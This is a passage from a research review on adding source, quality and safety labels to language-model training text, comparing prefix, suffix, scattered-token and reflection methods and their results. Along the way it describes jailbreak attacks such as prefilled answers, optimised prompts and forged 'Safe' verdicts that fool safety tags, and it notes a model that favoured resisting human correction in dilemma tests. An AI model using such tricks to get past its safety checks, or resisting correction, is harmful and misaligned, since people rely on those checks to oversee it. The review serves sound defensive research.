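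The same pattern appears in real text, but it is weaker. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with URLs beat the ordinary model by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples and by 0.2 when it contained none. The model trained with three-level quality scores trailed the ordinary model by 0.1 points with examples and by 0.9 without. This is weaker evidence than the grammar results, because worked examples show the format of the answer as well as revealing a source.

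### Metadata in a production model

The Chinese company StepFun labeled the training text for a large released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes the model, which has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example begins with a readable description of its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

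For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict the descriptions, which taught it how common each kind of text was. The developers then masked the descriptions so that the model trained only on predicting the text itself. They assumed it had learned to use the descriptions by then. MeCo masks its labels from the start.

StepFun reports no comparison with a model trained without metadata, so its model's good results aren't evidence that the labels helped. StepFun also used six small classifiers to sort web pages into five quality tiers. It discarded the two lowest tiers, but doesn't list quality among the facts in the labels. PaLM 2, with its toxicity labels, is closer to a test of value labels in a production model.

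### From sources to values

The drop in toxicity with Wikipedia's address is the result that applies most directly to value labels. It is a change in behaviour, and it shows that a label can still steer a model after a cooldown without labels. But Gao and colleagues didn't study post-training, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a finished assistant.

A source label such as Wikipedia's address affects the subject matter and style of a model's output as well as its values. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the prompt "Paris is known for" combined with the address of a medical news site produced a list of medical achievements that included the discovery of insulin, which took place in Toronto. The model had picked up the site's subject but not its accuracy. A good or bad tag applied to every kind of text can separate values from subject and style, provided the classifier that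 assigns the tag also separates them.

The reduction in training is less likely to carry over to a two-value tag, which is even coarser than the three-level quality score that produced no reduction. But the scored text had already passed a quality filter, so even its lowest level was fairly good. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the useful text and the junk differed far more in how much they helped the model, and a single token made a large difference. A tag on unfiltered web text might do the same, but none of these experiments tested that.

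Short prompts may do little damage when the tag is simple. In the grammar experiment, a label with one two-way choice barely affected accuracy at five tokens, and the failures came with labels that gave three or five choices. But the drop with three-level quality scores is a reason for caution, because questions to an assistant are often short.

The cooldown is harder to apply to value tags. Removing web addresses for the last tenth of training is harmless, but removing value tags means the model ends its training on insults with nothing to mark them as bad. A developer could filter the cooldown text, which is a much smaller job than filtering all the training text.

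Value labels also need to keep working when users want the opposite, but later text can weaken the effect of a label placed at the start. Castillo and colleagues therefore keep the labels outside the text. They describe each upcoming segment with a selection from 844 features, derived from another language model's internal activations, and feed these to a separate network. The main model can read that network's output, but the text can't change it. During training, they also splice together pieces of text so that the preceding words are less helpful and the model has to rely on the labels.

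Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts better than comparable open models steered by prompts or by changes to their activations. A 400-million-parameter version was also easier to steer and more robust than a standard left-to-right model of the same size trained with a matching recipe. Training with hundreds of descriptive labels also lets a developer decide after pretraining which ones to ask for, whereas a developer who uses only a good and a bad tag has to settle what "good" means before pretraining starts.

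## Labels placed after the text

A label at the end of a text trains the model to recognise bad text, but it might also change how the model reads and writes when no label is present. Fan and colleagues looked for such effects by putting the same metadata before documents in some training runs and after them in others.

### The same metadata in two positions

The runs with labels in front are the ones described in the previous section, which used models with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text. Special markers enclosed the metadata, and a random 10 per cent of the text had no metadata. The researchers gave each model nine tests of knowledge, common sense and language, without metadata in the prompts. Ordinary training produced an average score of 46.7 per cent.

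| Metadata | In front (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Two-digit quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in a language model's own words | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Placing the web address after the text instead of before it removed nearly all its benefit, whereas free-form topics worked equally well in both positions. Models trained with the best end labels (free-form topics and the three-level score) matched ordinary training after 80 billion tokens, compared with 60 billion for the best labels in front.

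Fan and colleagues suggest that predicting a topic or a score encourages the model to summarise the document in its hidden states, which may help with other tasks. Predicting a web address probably helps less, because much of the address is arbitrary and hard to infer from the text.

The researchers masked the loss on labels in front but kept it on labels at the end, so the two columns differ in more than label position. Keeping the loss on both would have made the comparison cleaner.

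A model trained with web addresses before the text and three-level quality scores after it did no better than one trained with only the web addresses.

### Coarse and fine quality scores

The two-digit quality score did better in front of the text, but the three-level score did better at the end.

The result with the score at the end is odd, because the two-digit score contains nearly all the information in the coarser one. A model could get about the same benefit by learning mainly the first digit, but this one learned to predict both digits very accurately. Fan and colleagues think it over-specialised in scoring documents and developed other skills less well as a result.

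They tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of a document from a model's hidden states. The model trained to predict two-digit scores did slightly better than the three-level model on probes for quality, but worse on probes for topic, especially in the early layers. This fits the idea that the two-digit model had learned more about quality and less about other things.

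The test scores support the explanation less well. With labels at the end, the whole difference between the two models comes from one test, on social situations, where the two-digit model scored 36.5 per cent and the three-level model 40.6. On the other eight tests, both average 48.0, compared with 47.3 for ordinary training. If the two-digit model had over-specialised, it would probably have done worse on more than one test. With labels in front, about two-thirds of the difference also comes from a single test, on common sense.

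The researchers averaged three training runs only for the set-ups that beat ordinary training, so the 46.6 for three-level scores placed before the text may come from a single run. The crossover is therefore only a weak reason to try coarse verdicts first when labels go at the end of a text. These scores also separate good pages from better ones, not acceptable text from harmful text as a safety verdict does.

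### Effects on the model's representations

Fan and colleagues also used probes to compare labelled models with the ordinary one. The probes predicted the topic and quality of web documents, and which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. They were least accurate on the ordinary model in all three tasks. Training with web addresses, either before or after the text, made writing style and quality easier to predict from the hidden states. The best models for predicting topic included two trained with labels at the end, one with web addresses and one with free-form topics.

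The probes used the hidden state at the hundredth token, or at the last token of a shorter document, with no label in the input. Training on suffix labels had therefore changed how the models represented text before any label could appear. This is expected if the label's loss sends gradients back through the document, as described earlier. The small gains on the nine tests show that the models' predictions changed too.

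Fan and colleagues didn't measure toxicity, however, so these changes don't show whether a suffix label makes a model write fewer insults.

Some of the gain from labels may also depend little on their content. The five meaningless tokens described earlier helped as much when placed before documents as three-level scores did when placed after them, while an empty pair of markers gave no benefit. Words in high-quality documents attended much less to the fourth of the five tokens than words in other documents did, but the attention patterns showed no clear grouping by topic or format.

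### Document identifiers

An identifier applies to only one document, so it shows what a model can recall from each position more precisely than a quality score, which applies to many. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to answer questions and cite the training document that contained the answer. They created 100,000 short documents about invented people, each with an identifier made from surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, fine-tuned it to give answers with citations for half of them, and tested it on the other half.

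Placing a single identifier at the start or end of a document led to poor citations. When the identifier comes first, the model is never trained to predict it from the facts, so we would expect this failure from the reversal curse. When it comes last, the model is trained to predict it, but always with the whole document in context, whereas a question about where someone works requires the model to recall the identifier from one fact.

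Putting the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered a question correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3 per cent of the time. It answered 88.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 80.9 per cent for a model trained without identifiers. But repeating the identifier increased the number of tokens by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

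Putting the identifier at the start also made the model answer far fewer questions correctly. Khalifa and colleagues think this happened because the model had learned to recall facts with the identifier in its context, and questions don't include it. They also found a way to use a single identifier at the end, by training the model to follow its answer with the rest of the source document and then the identifier. This gave reasonable citations, presumably because it recreated the context in which the model had learned the identifier.

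Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the approach in *Cite Pretrain* on longer and more varied documents, with titles as identifiers. One set of documents was fictional and written after the model's original training. On questions about these, only 2.4 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were right when the title came at the end of each passage, and 2.5 per cent when it came after each fact. Repeating the identifier evidently works less well when a question doesn't closely match a sentence in the document.

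The researchers then added two kinds of generated questions and answers. Some questions named a title and asked for a fact, and others asked for an answer with its source. Together they raised the share of correct citations to 24.4 per cent. The questions that asked for a source gave 21.6 per cent by themselves, and those that named a title gave 12.6 per cent.

A further experiment on the fictional documents varied what the model read before naming the source. The table shows how often its first choice was right.

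| What the model reads first | Title at the end (%) | The same, with more passes over the text (%) | Practice in both directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| Part of the document | 5.8 | 10.6 | 72.8 |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6 | 6.6 | 66.4 |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 |

More passes over the same text greatly improved recall from the whole document but slightly reduced recall from a question and answer. The model had learned to recognise the document in almost exactly the form it had seen. Paraphrases of the facts helped less than explicit practice in citing them, so variety alone doesn't explain the results in the last column. However, Huang and colleagues also used several times as much text for that column as the original documents contained.

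Value labels should carry over more easily, since each one follows many different texts. But a verdict at the end of a ten-page document could still fail in a similar way, because the model may learn to judge whole documents of that kind without learning which sentence made this document unsafe. Labelling shorter passages would make this less likely.

### Verdicts as a safety filter

A label at the end of a text is most directly useful when a program acts on it. *SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained chat models to end every answer with the tag "harmful" or "harmless". A simple filter then removes the tag from answers tagged harmless and delivers them, but replaces any answer tagged harmful with a fixed message.

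In the first stage of training, the models practised explaining why pieces of text were harmful or harmless. In the second, they trained on ordinary answers followed by the harmless tag and on harmful answers, written by GPT-3.5, followed by the harmful tag. Models that had only the first stage never tagged their answers, so learning to judge text didn't by itself teach them to judge their own.

The researchers tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, and measured the attack success rate, the share of jailbreaks that draw a harmful answer. For two versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, the rate fell from 61.1 to 5.2 per cent and from 57.8 to 7.2 per cent. Telling the models in the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered it only to 44.0 and 41.9 per cent. Scores on general tests changed by less than one per cent.

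The filter did worse on a broader collection of attacks, which succeeded 38.2 and 28.9 per cent of the time. Many of these asked for legal, financial or health advice, which OpenAI's usage rules restricted but which isn't necessarily harmful. Adding labelled examples of such requests to the first stage taught the models to flag them and brought both rates below 10 per cent.

Self-Guard is designed to have the model answer every question in detail instead of refusing, and it relies on the tag for safety. This avoids teaching the model to reject harmless questions. But the loss covers the answers as well as the tags, so the model is also trained to write the harmful answers in its training data. Anyone who runs it without the filter can read its harmful answers.

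The filter also depends on one short prediction, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer with a harmless tag will get past it. To make the tag harder to manipulate, Wang and colleagues replaced the tag's two words with codes that a developer could keep secret, such as 5678 for "harmless". The attack success rate stayed at 5.2 per cent, but they didn't report an attack aimed at the tag.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model against such attacks in *STShield*. The model produces one verdict token, "safe" or "harm", after the token that ends its answer. Other methods also use this position for self-assessment. During training, a search program altered the numerical representation of a harmful request to get both a harmful answer and a "safe" verdict. The model was then trained on the resulting answer with the correct verdict.

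| Attack | Vicuna-13B, before and after (%) | Llama-2-7B, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100 → 30 | 100 → 12 |
| AdvPrompter | 100 → 34 | 98 → 0 |
| PAIR | 36 → 18 | 18 → 2 |
| TAP | 28 → 22 | 18 → 2 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 78 → 28 | 6 → 10 |

These attacks adapt to the model, which makes them a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. The figures are less certain than they look, because an attack counted as successful whenever the answer lacked a standard refusal phrase. The same rule determined which training answers counted as harmful. STShield also lowered the models' scores for answering ordinary questions, from 6.54 to 6.24 for Vicuna and from 6.26 to 6.08 for Llama.

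In one published example, a jailbreak asks for content that glorifies terrorism. The model correctly labels its response "harm", but only after listing the content.

A filter that waits for the final token must also hold back the whole answer until then. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) avoids the wait with a separate verifier that reads the language model's hidden states and scores the answer at every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. The verifier's training labels mark positions as safe before the first unsafe point and unsafe from that point on. The language model's own parameters stay fixed, so training the verifier can't change what the model would write.

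A filter can also put the label before the text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that standard guard models, which check conversations for another model, read the text and then predict "safe" or "unsafe". The paper instead compares how probable the text would be under each label and uses the difference as a safety score. This is the same calculation that the insult example used for a model trained with labels in front.

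### When learning to judge changes the answers

So far, the filters have caught harmful answers, but there is little evidence that the models wrote fewer of them. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice in judging answers also changes how a model answers, using models that write out their reasoning before they respond.

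They sampled answers from each model and had Claude Sonnet 4 write a critique of each one, ending with a verdict of safe or unsafe. They then trained the model on about 6,000 of these critiques. The loss covered only the critique and the verdict, so the model was never trained to write the answers, safe or unsafe. The table gives attack success rates for a 14-billion-parameter model. StrongREJECT contains direct harmful requests, while the other two tests disguise them.

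| Training | StrongREJECT (%) | Fortress (%) | WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Imitating safe answers | 0.6 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| Critique and verdict | 0.6 | 19.2 | 6.8 |
| Verdict only | 2.9 | 46.8 | 22.4 |
| Critique only | 7.3 | 18.8 | 7.6 |

Training on judgments made the answers much safer, even without filtering out bad ones. It worked better against disguised requests than training on safe answers did. A suffix can therefore change what a model writes, even when the loss excludes the text before it.

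Of these, the bare verdict is closest to a tag such as "Unsafe: insult." The verdict nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests and halved the success rate on WildJailbreak, but made little difference on Fortress. Most of the protection against disguised requests came from the written critique. A developer who wants a signal at the end of a text to affect behaviour therefore has reason to use sentences of explanation rather than a one-word verdict. The same applies to reflections at the end of a document.

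The models' reasoning suggests how the effect works. In a separate test under attack, GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning examined the safety of the planned answer. The reasoning did so in 16.0 per cent of cases before training and 50.4 per cent after, and the answers that followed such a check were almost always safe. The model had learned to write critiques after answers, but now often wrote a similar check before answering, so the check was part of the context for the answer, as a prefix label would be.

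These checks don't account for the whole improvement. The share of safe answers in the same test rose from 30.4 to 78.8 per cent overall, and the figures imply a rise from about 17 to 58 per cent in the cases without a check. Some of that second rise could be because the remaining prompts were different, but it could also come from changes in the parameters the model uses for both answers and judgments.

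The transfer was much weaker in the other direction, from writing safe answers to judging them. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models judged finished answers using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 before training and 89.3 after training on critiques. Training it to imitate safe answers instead made its own answers safer but lowered its score to 53.9, below the 60.4 expected from random guessing.

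These were capable models that already reasoned before answering, and their training prompts included a list of safety concerns. A model early in pretraining does not yet reason this way, so a label at the end of a web page has fewer ways to influence what the model writes next.

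## Tags and commentary placed inside the text

Three recent pretraining methods put safety marks in the middle of documents, where a mark can act as both a suffix to the text before it and a prefix to the text after it. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning token at random through the harmful text used to train their model, SafeLM. Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues propose in *Beyond Safe Data*, adds a short verdict after every segment of a document. Synthetic Persona Pretraining, from Minder and colleagues, inserts a comment in the voice of the future assistant. The table below shows how the library post might look under each method, with an invented comment in the last row.

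| Method | The post as it enters training |
|---|---|
| SafeLM | The library closes at *(warning)* six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. Bring your card. |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | The library closes at six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. Bring your card. *Unsafe: insult. (end)* |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | The library closes at six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. *I'd point out the sign without insulting anyone, since people deserve respect (article on dignity).* Bring your card. |

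The verdict in the second row comes at the end only because the post is short enough to fit in one segment. All three groups trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with the same basic architecture but on different text, so their results are only roughly comparable.

### Scattered warnings

Maini and colleagues scored their training text for harm and inserted the warning token at random positions in the unsafe passages. The number of warnings was 5 per cent of the passage's length in tokens, so a 1,000-token passage got about 50. They also tried 3 and 10 per cent, but 5 per cent gave the lowest attack success rate.

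The model learns to predict the warning like any other token, as *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* confirms. At any position in an unsafe passage, the chance that a warning comes next is about 0.05, and in safe text it is zero. A well-trained model's prediction should therefore be

p(warning next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(passage is unsafe | text so far)

If an opening has a 40 per cent chance of belonging to an unsafe passage, the model should give the warning a probability of 2 per cent. A program can read this probability at every token, without waiting for a verdict.

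Safe Beam Search, SafeLM's decoding method, uses the estimate to choose between possible answers. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each by one token in several ways, and keeps the most probable results. The safe version first discards the half of these extended answers after which the warning is most probable, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Checking for the warning takes an extra prediction for every candidate. The rule is relative, so if all the candidates are harmful, the less harmful half survives. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, generation also stops if the model produces the warning itself, and the paper notes that a developer could then substitute a standard refusal.

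Without such a method, the warning could even make harmful text more likely. When the model writes a warning into its answer, the warning becomes part of the context, and in training it always accompanied harmful text. Korbak and colleagues blocked their models from writing the bad tag for the same reason.

Maini and colleagues combined the tag with other changes to the training data. They tested each model after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless material, in this case school mathematics problems. Such training can undo a model's refusals even though it has nothing to do with safety.

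| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| The same, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0 |
| Full method, with the tag and the search | 8.4 |

They also tested whether the tag has to be in the pretraining data. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8 per cent for a model with the tag in pretraining and about 30 per cent for a model with ordinary pretraining and the tag only in instruction tuning. This supports using the tag early, but the gap probably overstates the benefit of doing so. The 8 per cent matches the result of the full method, which also includes the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. Those three lowered the rate from 38.8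 to 20.0 per cent without any tag, so if the other model had none of them in pretraining, they account for part of the gap.

### Warnings that come before the harm

Li and colleagues object that a randomly placed tag may appear before the unsafe content it is supposed to mark, so it can't serve as a judgment of what precedes it. They also say that SafeLM's tags are much less effective without the special search.

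An unsafe passage may open with several harmless sentences, and the objection is correct that warnings among them don't show the model where the harm begins. The model can still learn from these warnings which harmless openings tend to lead to harm.

But the random positions suit the search, which has to compare partial answers after every token. If the warning came only at the end of each segment, its probability in the middle of a sentence would be close to zero whether the text was safe or not. An early warning is also usually followed by others. With a 5 per cent chance at each position, the first warning comes after about 20 tokens on average, and only 0.6 per cent of unsafe passages would go 100 tokens without one. Most of the text in a long unsafe passage therefore has warnings on both sides, and the model learns to write that text with a warning already in its context.

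The objection matters more for ordinary decoding, where nothing acts on the warning. A verdict that leads directly to an end token can stop an answer without a special search. But Li and colleagues compared their own model with the released SafeLM, which differs from it in training text, post-training and safety classifier, so their results don't isolate the effect of placement. On a set of model responses, their classifier scored 93.8 on a combined measure of accuracy on safe and unsafe text, and SafeLM's scored 77.9. A fair test would put the same labels at random positions in one run and at regular positions in another.

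### A verdict after every segment

To prepare text for Safety Reflection Pretraining, a program splits each document into sentences and joins neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier with 600 million parameters labels each segment "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The program adds this label between the markers that reasoning models use around their thoughts, and after an unsafe label it adds the token that ends a text. It then puts the segments back in their original order, so the rest of the document still follows an unsafe segment in training.

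Li and colleagues pretrained a model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on example conversations with verdicts in the same format. Each answer in these conversations starts with a verdict on the user's request and has another verdict after each segment. The model trains on both the answers and the verdicts. In use, it writes its own verdicts, and after a verdict of "unsafe" it normally produces the end token. Unlike the final tag in Self-Guard, these verdicts can stop an answer partway through, although the model may already have written up to a segment of harmful text.

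To find out which stage of training matters, the researchers trained models with verdicts in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker supplies the first few characters of the answer. In the other, which they tried on two sets of requests, a program optimises the wording of the request.

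| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Prefilled answers (%) | Optimised requests, set 1 (%) | Optimised requests, set 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Yes | No | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| No | Yes | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Adding verdicts only to pretraining gave no protection, and on one set of requests the model did much worse than it did without verdicts. Most of the improvement came from post-training. When the verdicts were in post-training, also adding them to pretraining more than halved the remaining harmful answers to prefilled attacks.

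The pretrained habit of writing verdicts reduced harmful completions at first. Before any post-training, the model pretrained on text with verdicts completed 2.9 per cent of harmful openings, compared with 9.9 per cent for the ordinary model. Post-training on conversations without verdicts evidently trained the model to stop writing them.

Pretraining on verdicts also made the model better at recognising harm. It caught 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 per cent for the model that had verdicts only in post-training. Its precision, the share of its unsafe verdicts that were right, was slightly lower, at 94.9 per cent compared with 97.8. When the attacks succeeded against the model with verdicts only in post-training, a common reason was that it labelled harmful text as safe. It was also more likely than the other model to stop writing verdicts.

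The protection reduced general ability only slightly. The protected model averaged 46.8 per cent on six tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 47.6 for the ordinary model, and a judge rated slightly more of the protected model's answers to harmless requests as helpful.

### How often to judge, and what to add

The spacing of the verdicts also matters. Li and colleagues trained smaller models, with 360 million parameters, on segments of up to 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words. Harmful answers were least common with the shortest segments. In order of segment length, the rates were 21.2, 27.0, 39.4 and 33.0 per cent on prefilled attacks, and 4.4, 29.8, 24.2 and 6.4 per cent on one set of optimised requests.

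The shortest segments were best in every test, but results didn't worsen steadily as segments got longer. With 1,000-word segments, most answers would contain only two verdicts, one on the request at the start and one at the end. The good result in the last case suggests that the opening verdict provides much of the protection when the attacker can't supply the start of the answer. A prefilled answer skips that verdict, so the model has to recognize the harm later.

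In another version, the researchers followed each verdict with a hint of about 15 words on what the next segment would say. The verdict still describes the text before it, but the hint describes the text after it, as a prefix label does. With hints, harmful answers to prefilled attacks fell from 7.5 to 0.3 per cent. The share of answers without a clear refusal fell only from 10.9 to 8.8 per cent, which means many of those answers neither refused nor helped the attacker. The hints came from a much larger safety model, with 20 billion parameters, so their content may have helped as much as their position.

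### Harmful answers from harmless facts

The usual alternative to labelling bad text is to remove or rewrite it. Li and colleagues built an artificial environment, MedSafetyWorld, to test whether a model trained only on acceptable text can still give harmful answers. It contains 10,000 invented compounds that lead, alone or in pairs, to 1,500 health outcomes, some of them labelled unsafe.

In this world, saying that drug B leads to heart failure is acceptable, because a patient may need to know about side effects. Starting from heart failure and naming a drug that causes it is harmful, because that answers someone who wants to hurt another person. The researchers call these the forward and reverse directions. They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then post-trained them on data that included refusals of harmful questions.

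| Treatment of the pretraining text | Harmful answers after prefilling (%) | Harmful answers after benign fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful reverse statements | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Rewrite them with a warning of the danger | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Remove every statement with an unsafe outcome | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Remove harmful reverse statements and add verdicts | 7.6 | 2.2 |

A harmful answer counted only if it named the right compound. On average, about 13 of the 10,000 compounds cause a given outcome on their own, so a guess would almost never be right. The models had therefore inferred harmful answers from acceptable statements. Removing every unsafe outcome prevented this but reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. With verdicts, accuracy on those questions was 75.0 per cent.

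This seems to conflict with the reversal curse, since the filtered text gives the unsafe facts only in the forward direction. But the training text also contained reverse statements about safe outcomes, and statements that mention a compound and its outcome together without specifying which causes which. If some of these put the outcome first, the model practised predicting the compound from the outcome. Related things also appear in many orders in real web text, so filters that look for explicit instructions could miss similar material.

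When the attacker started the answer with a forged "Safe" verdict, the model trained with verdicts only in post-training gave the harmful answer 44.2 per cent of the time, more often than the filtered model trained with no verdicts. A false label at the start of an answer can evidently mislead a model that has learned to trust labels. Broader practice with verdicts, in pretraining as well as post-training, reduced the rate to 7.6 per cent.

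In a harder version, compounds acted through an intermediate change in the body, so the model had to connect two facts. The forged verdict succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time against the model trained with verdicts only in post-training, and 16.8 per cent against the model trained with verdicts in both training stages.

Safety is unusually simple in MedSafetyWorld, because the direction of the question and the outcome determine whether an answer is harmful. The experiment supports the argument that training on clean text doesn't guarantee safe answers, but its percentages don't predict how often a model trained on clean real text would give unsafe ones.

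### Reflections in the assistant's voice

Minder and colleagues wanted the comments to teach values as well as recognition. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. A language model then read the first part of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing any relevant articles. The reflection follows a special token that means "assistant".

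They annotated 51.4 million documents, about 10 per cent of the total. Half of the annotated tokens came from documents a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest came from a random sample of harmless documents. Without the harmless half, the assistant's voice would have appeared only next to harmful content. The reflections added 2.7 billion tokens to a training set of 500 billion.

The reflection goes in at a random point so that the model being trained can't learn a fixed position for it. Fewer reflections go in the first fifth of the document, where they would have little text to discuss. The model that writes the reflection is given only the text before the insertion point, so the reflection can't reveal how the document continues.

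The researchers then blocked the rest of the document from attending to the reflection and numbered the later tokens as though they directly followed the earlier text. The model still learns to write the reflection from the text before it, but learns to write the text after it as if the reflection weren't there. In the library post, the model can't use the comment to predict "Bring your card". The comment works like a suffix label on the text before it, even though it is in the middle of the document.

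This choice keeps ordinary documents natural, since web pages don't normally continue after an assistant interrupts them. It also means the method can't show whether learning text in light of a comment makes a model behave better.

Generating the reflections took about 13,000 hours of GPU time, roughly twice the 6,300 hours for one pretraining run of the larger, 3-billion-parameter model. A developer could reuse the reflections for other models. Generation time depends on the amount of text, so it would be a smaller share of total GPU time for a larger model.

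### What the reflections changed

To measure constitution following, the researchers gave each model 678 situations with four possible actions. Only one action complied with the constitution, which the model couldn't see. They compared the probabilities of the answers instead of asking the model to explain a choice. All models had the same post-training. The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, which trained on 100 billion tokens, were:

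| Pretraining | Constitution following (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 |
| No loss on harmful documents | 30 |
| Reflections only at the end of pretraining | 28 |
| Reflections throughout | 37 |
| Reflections throughout and again at the end | 36 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the ordinary model had learned almost nothing that helped with this test. Chance variation on a test of this length is about 3 or 4 points either way, so the advantage of early reflections is fairly clear. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the ordinary model scored 55.2 per cent and the one with reflections throughout scored 66.7 per cent.

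Another test used dilemmas in which an AI has to choose between two actions, at least one of them risky, such as deceiving someone or seeking power. At the smaller scale, all the models chose the risky action between 62.7 and 67.0 per cent of the time. At the larger scale, the model with reflections throughout chose it 18.2 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. It also prioritised truthfulness and justice, while the ordinary model favoured learning and creativity. However, the ordinary model did best in dilemmas about resisting human correction, an important exception because accepting correction is a central aim of AI safety.

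### Moving and rewording the reflections

The researchers then used the smaller model to test changes to one feature of the reflections at a time. When the reflections moved from the middle of the document to the end, the model followed the constitution clearly less well. It was also marginally worse at resisting attacks and slightly better on the risk dilemmas. The dilemmas hardly distinguished any of the methods at this scale, so that slight improvement is weak evidence of a benefit.

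Here the model couldn't use a comment in the middle for the text after it, so the benefit can't come from influencing that text, which is the usual argument for placing comments there. One possible source is variety, because reflections at random points give the model practice in responding to unfinished text of many lengths. If reflections always follow a complete document, the model may connect the assistant's voice with the end of a web page, which is not much like a user's question.

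The wording mattered at least as much as the position. Models trained with third-person reflections, or with short summaries instead of reflections, followed the constitution about as well as the ordinary model and resisted attacks only slightly better. The summaries added good text about the document without showing how the assistant would respond to it, so extra high-quality text doesn't explain the main result. The weak results from third-person reflections suggest that the model needs examples in the assistant's own voice for the values to carry over to its answers.

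Removing the loss on harmful documents, while keeping it on the reflections, also lowered constitution following to near the ordinary level. This is surprising, because the model still read the documents and practised writing the same comments. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on critiques alone made answers safer. Their models could already reason and had finished pretraining, whereas this one was still learning language. Learning to predict a harmful document may help a small model better understand what the reflection is about.

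Restricting the reflections to only harmful or only harmless documents weakened both constitution following and resistance to attacks. Reflections that explained a refusal improved the dilemma score but did worse on the other two measures. All the variants refused between 13.6 and 17.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 33.2 per cent for SafeLM.

### Persona binding

A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and the reflections add one more. Post-training has to make the model answer users as this writer, a connection Minder and colleagues call persona binding, where a persona is the set of values, traits and habits that stays the same across one speaker's texts.

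To create it, they fine-tuned the models on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the style of the reflections, with the same kind of citations. The language model that wrote the reflections also wrote these answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the models on the same questions with the original answers from public datasets.

The advantage on the risk dilemmas appeared only with the matching answers. At the end of pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections was 2.8 points better than the ordinary one, and after matching post-training it was 18.2 points better. On constitution following, the gap grew from 2.8 points, which could be chance, to 11.5. The researchers used different prompts before and after post-training, so the change in each gap is less certain than the gaps themselves.

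Starting each answer with the special token from pretraining had only a small effect, while the style and content of the answers had a large one. This may be why Li and colleagues' verdicts gave no protection without post-training, since ordinary conversations contain nothing like them. Maini and colleagues had also put tagged examples in a tenth of their instruction-tuning data so that the model would not forget what the warning meant.

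Matching answers also helped models without reflections. Across the five smaller models, including the ordinary one, they lowered average attack success rates from 35.1–43.7 per cent to 13.9–19.4 per cent. Good post-training answers therefore account for much of the resistance to attacks, and the drop alone doesn't show that binding took place.

A better test checked for content that the model could only have learned in pretraining. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every conversation that cited the article, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and asked questions that called for the missing article. The ordinary model never cited it, but the model with reflections did so 21 per cent as often as after full post-training. Four of the five articles reappeared in its answers, so the model had carried specific content from comments on web pages into its conversations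 with users.

### Early and late introduction

The evidence on when in training to introduce the marks is mixed. Minder and colleagues' larger models scored 19 points higher on the risk dilemmas and 14 points higher on the harder constitution questions when reflections appeared throughout pretraining rather than only in its last stage. At the smaller scale, the advantages were only about 4 and 7 points. Late reflections protected against attacks at least as well as early ones, perhaps because the model had seen them more recently.

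Timing may not fully explain the difference in values, because the late version also took the loss only on the reflections. When the researchers removed the loss on harmful documents from the early version, its adherence to the constitution also fell close to the ordinary level. The two cases differ, since the late model had already learned to predict the documents earlier in training. Still, the benefit may depend on learning the document and its reflection together, and a late run with the loss on both would help to settle this.

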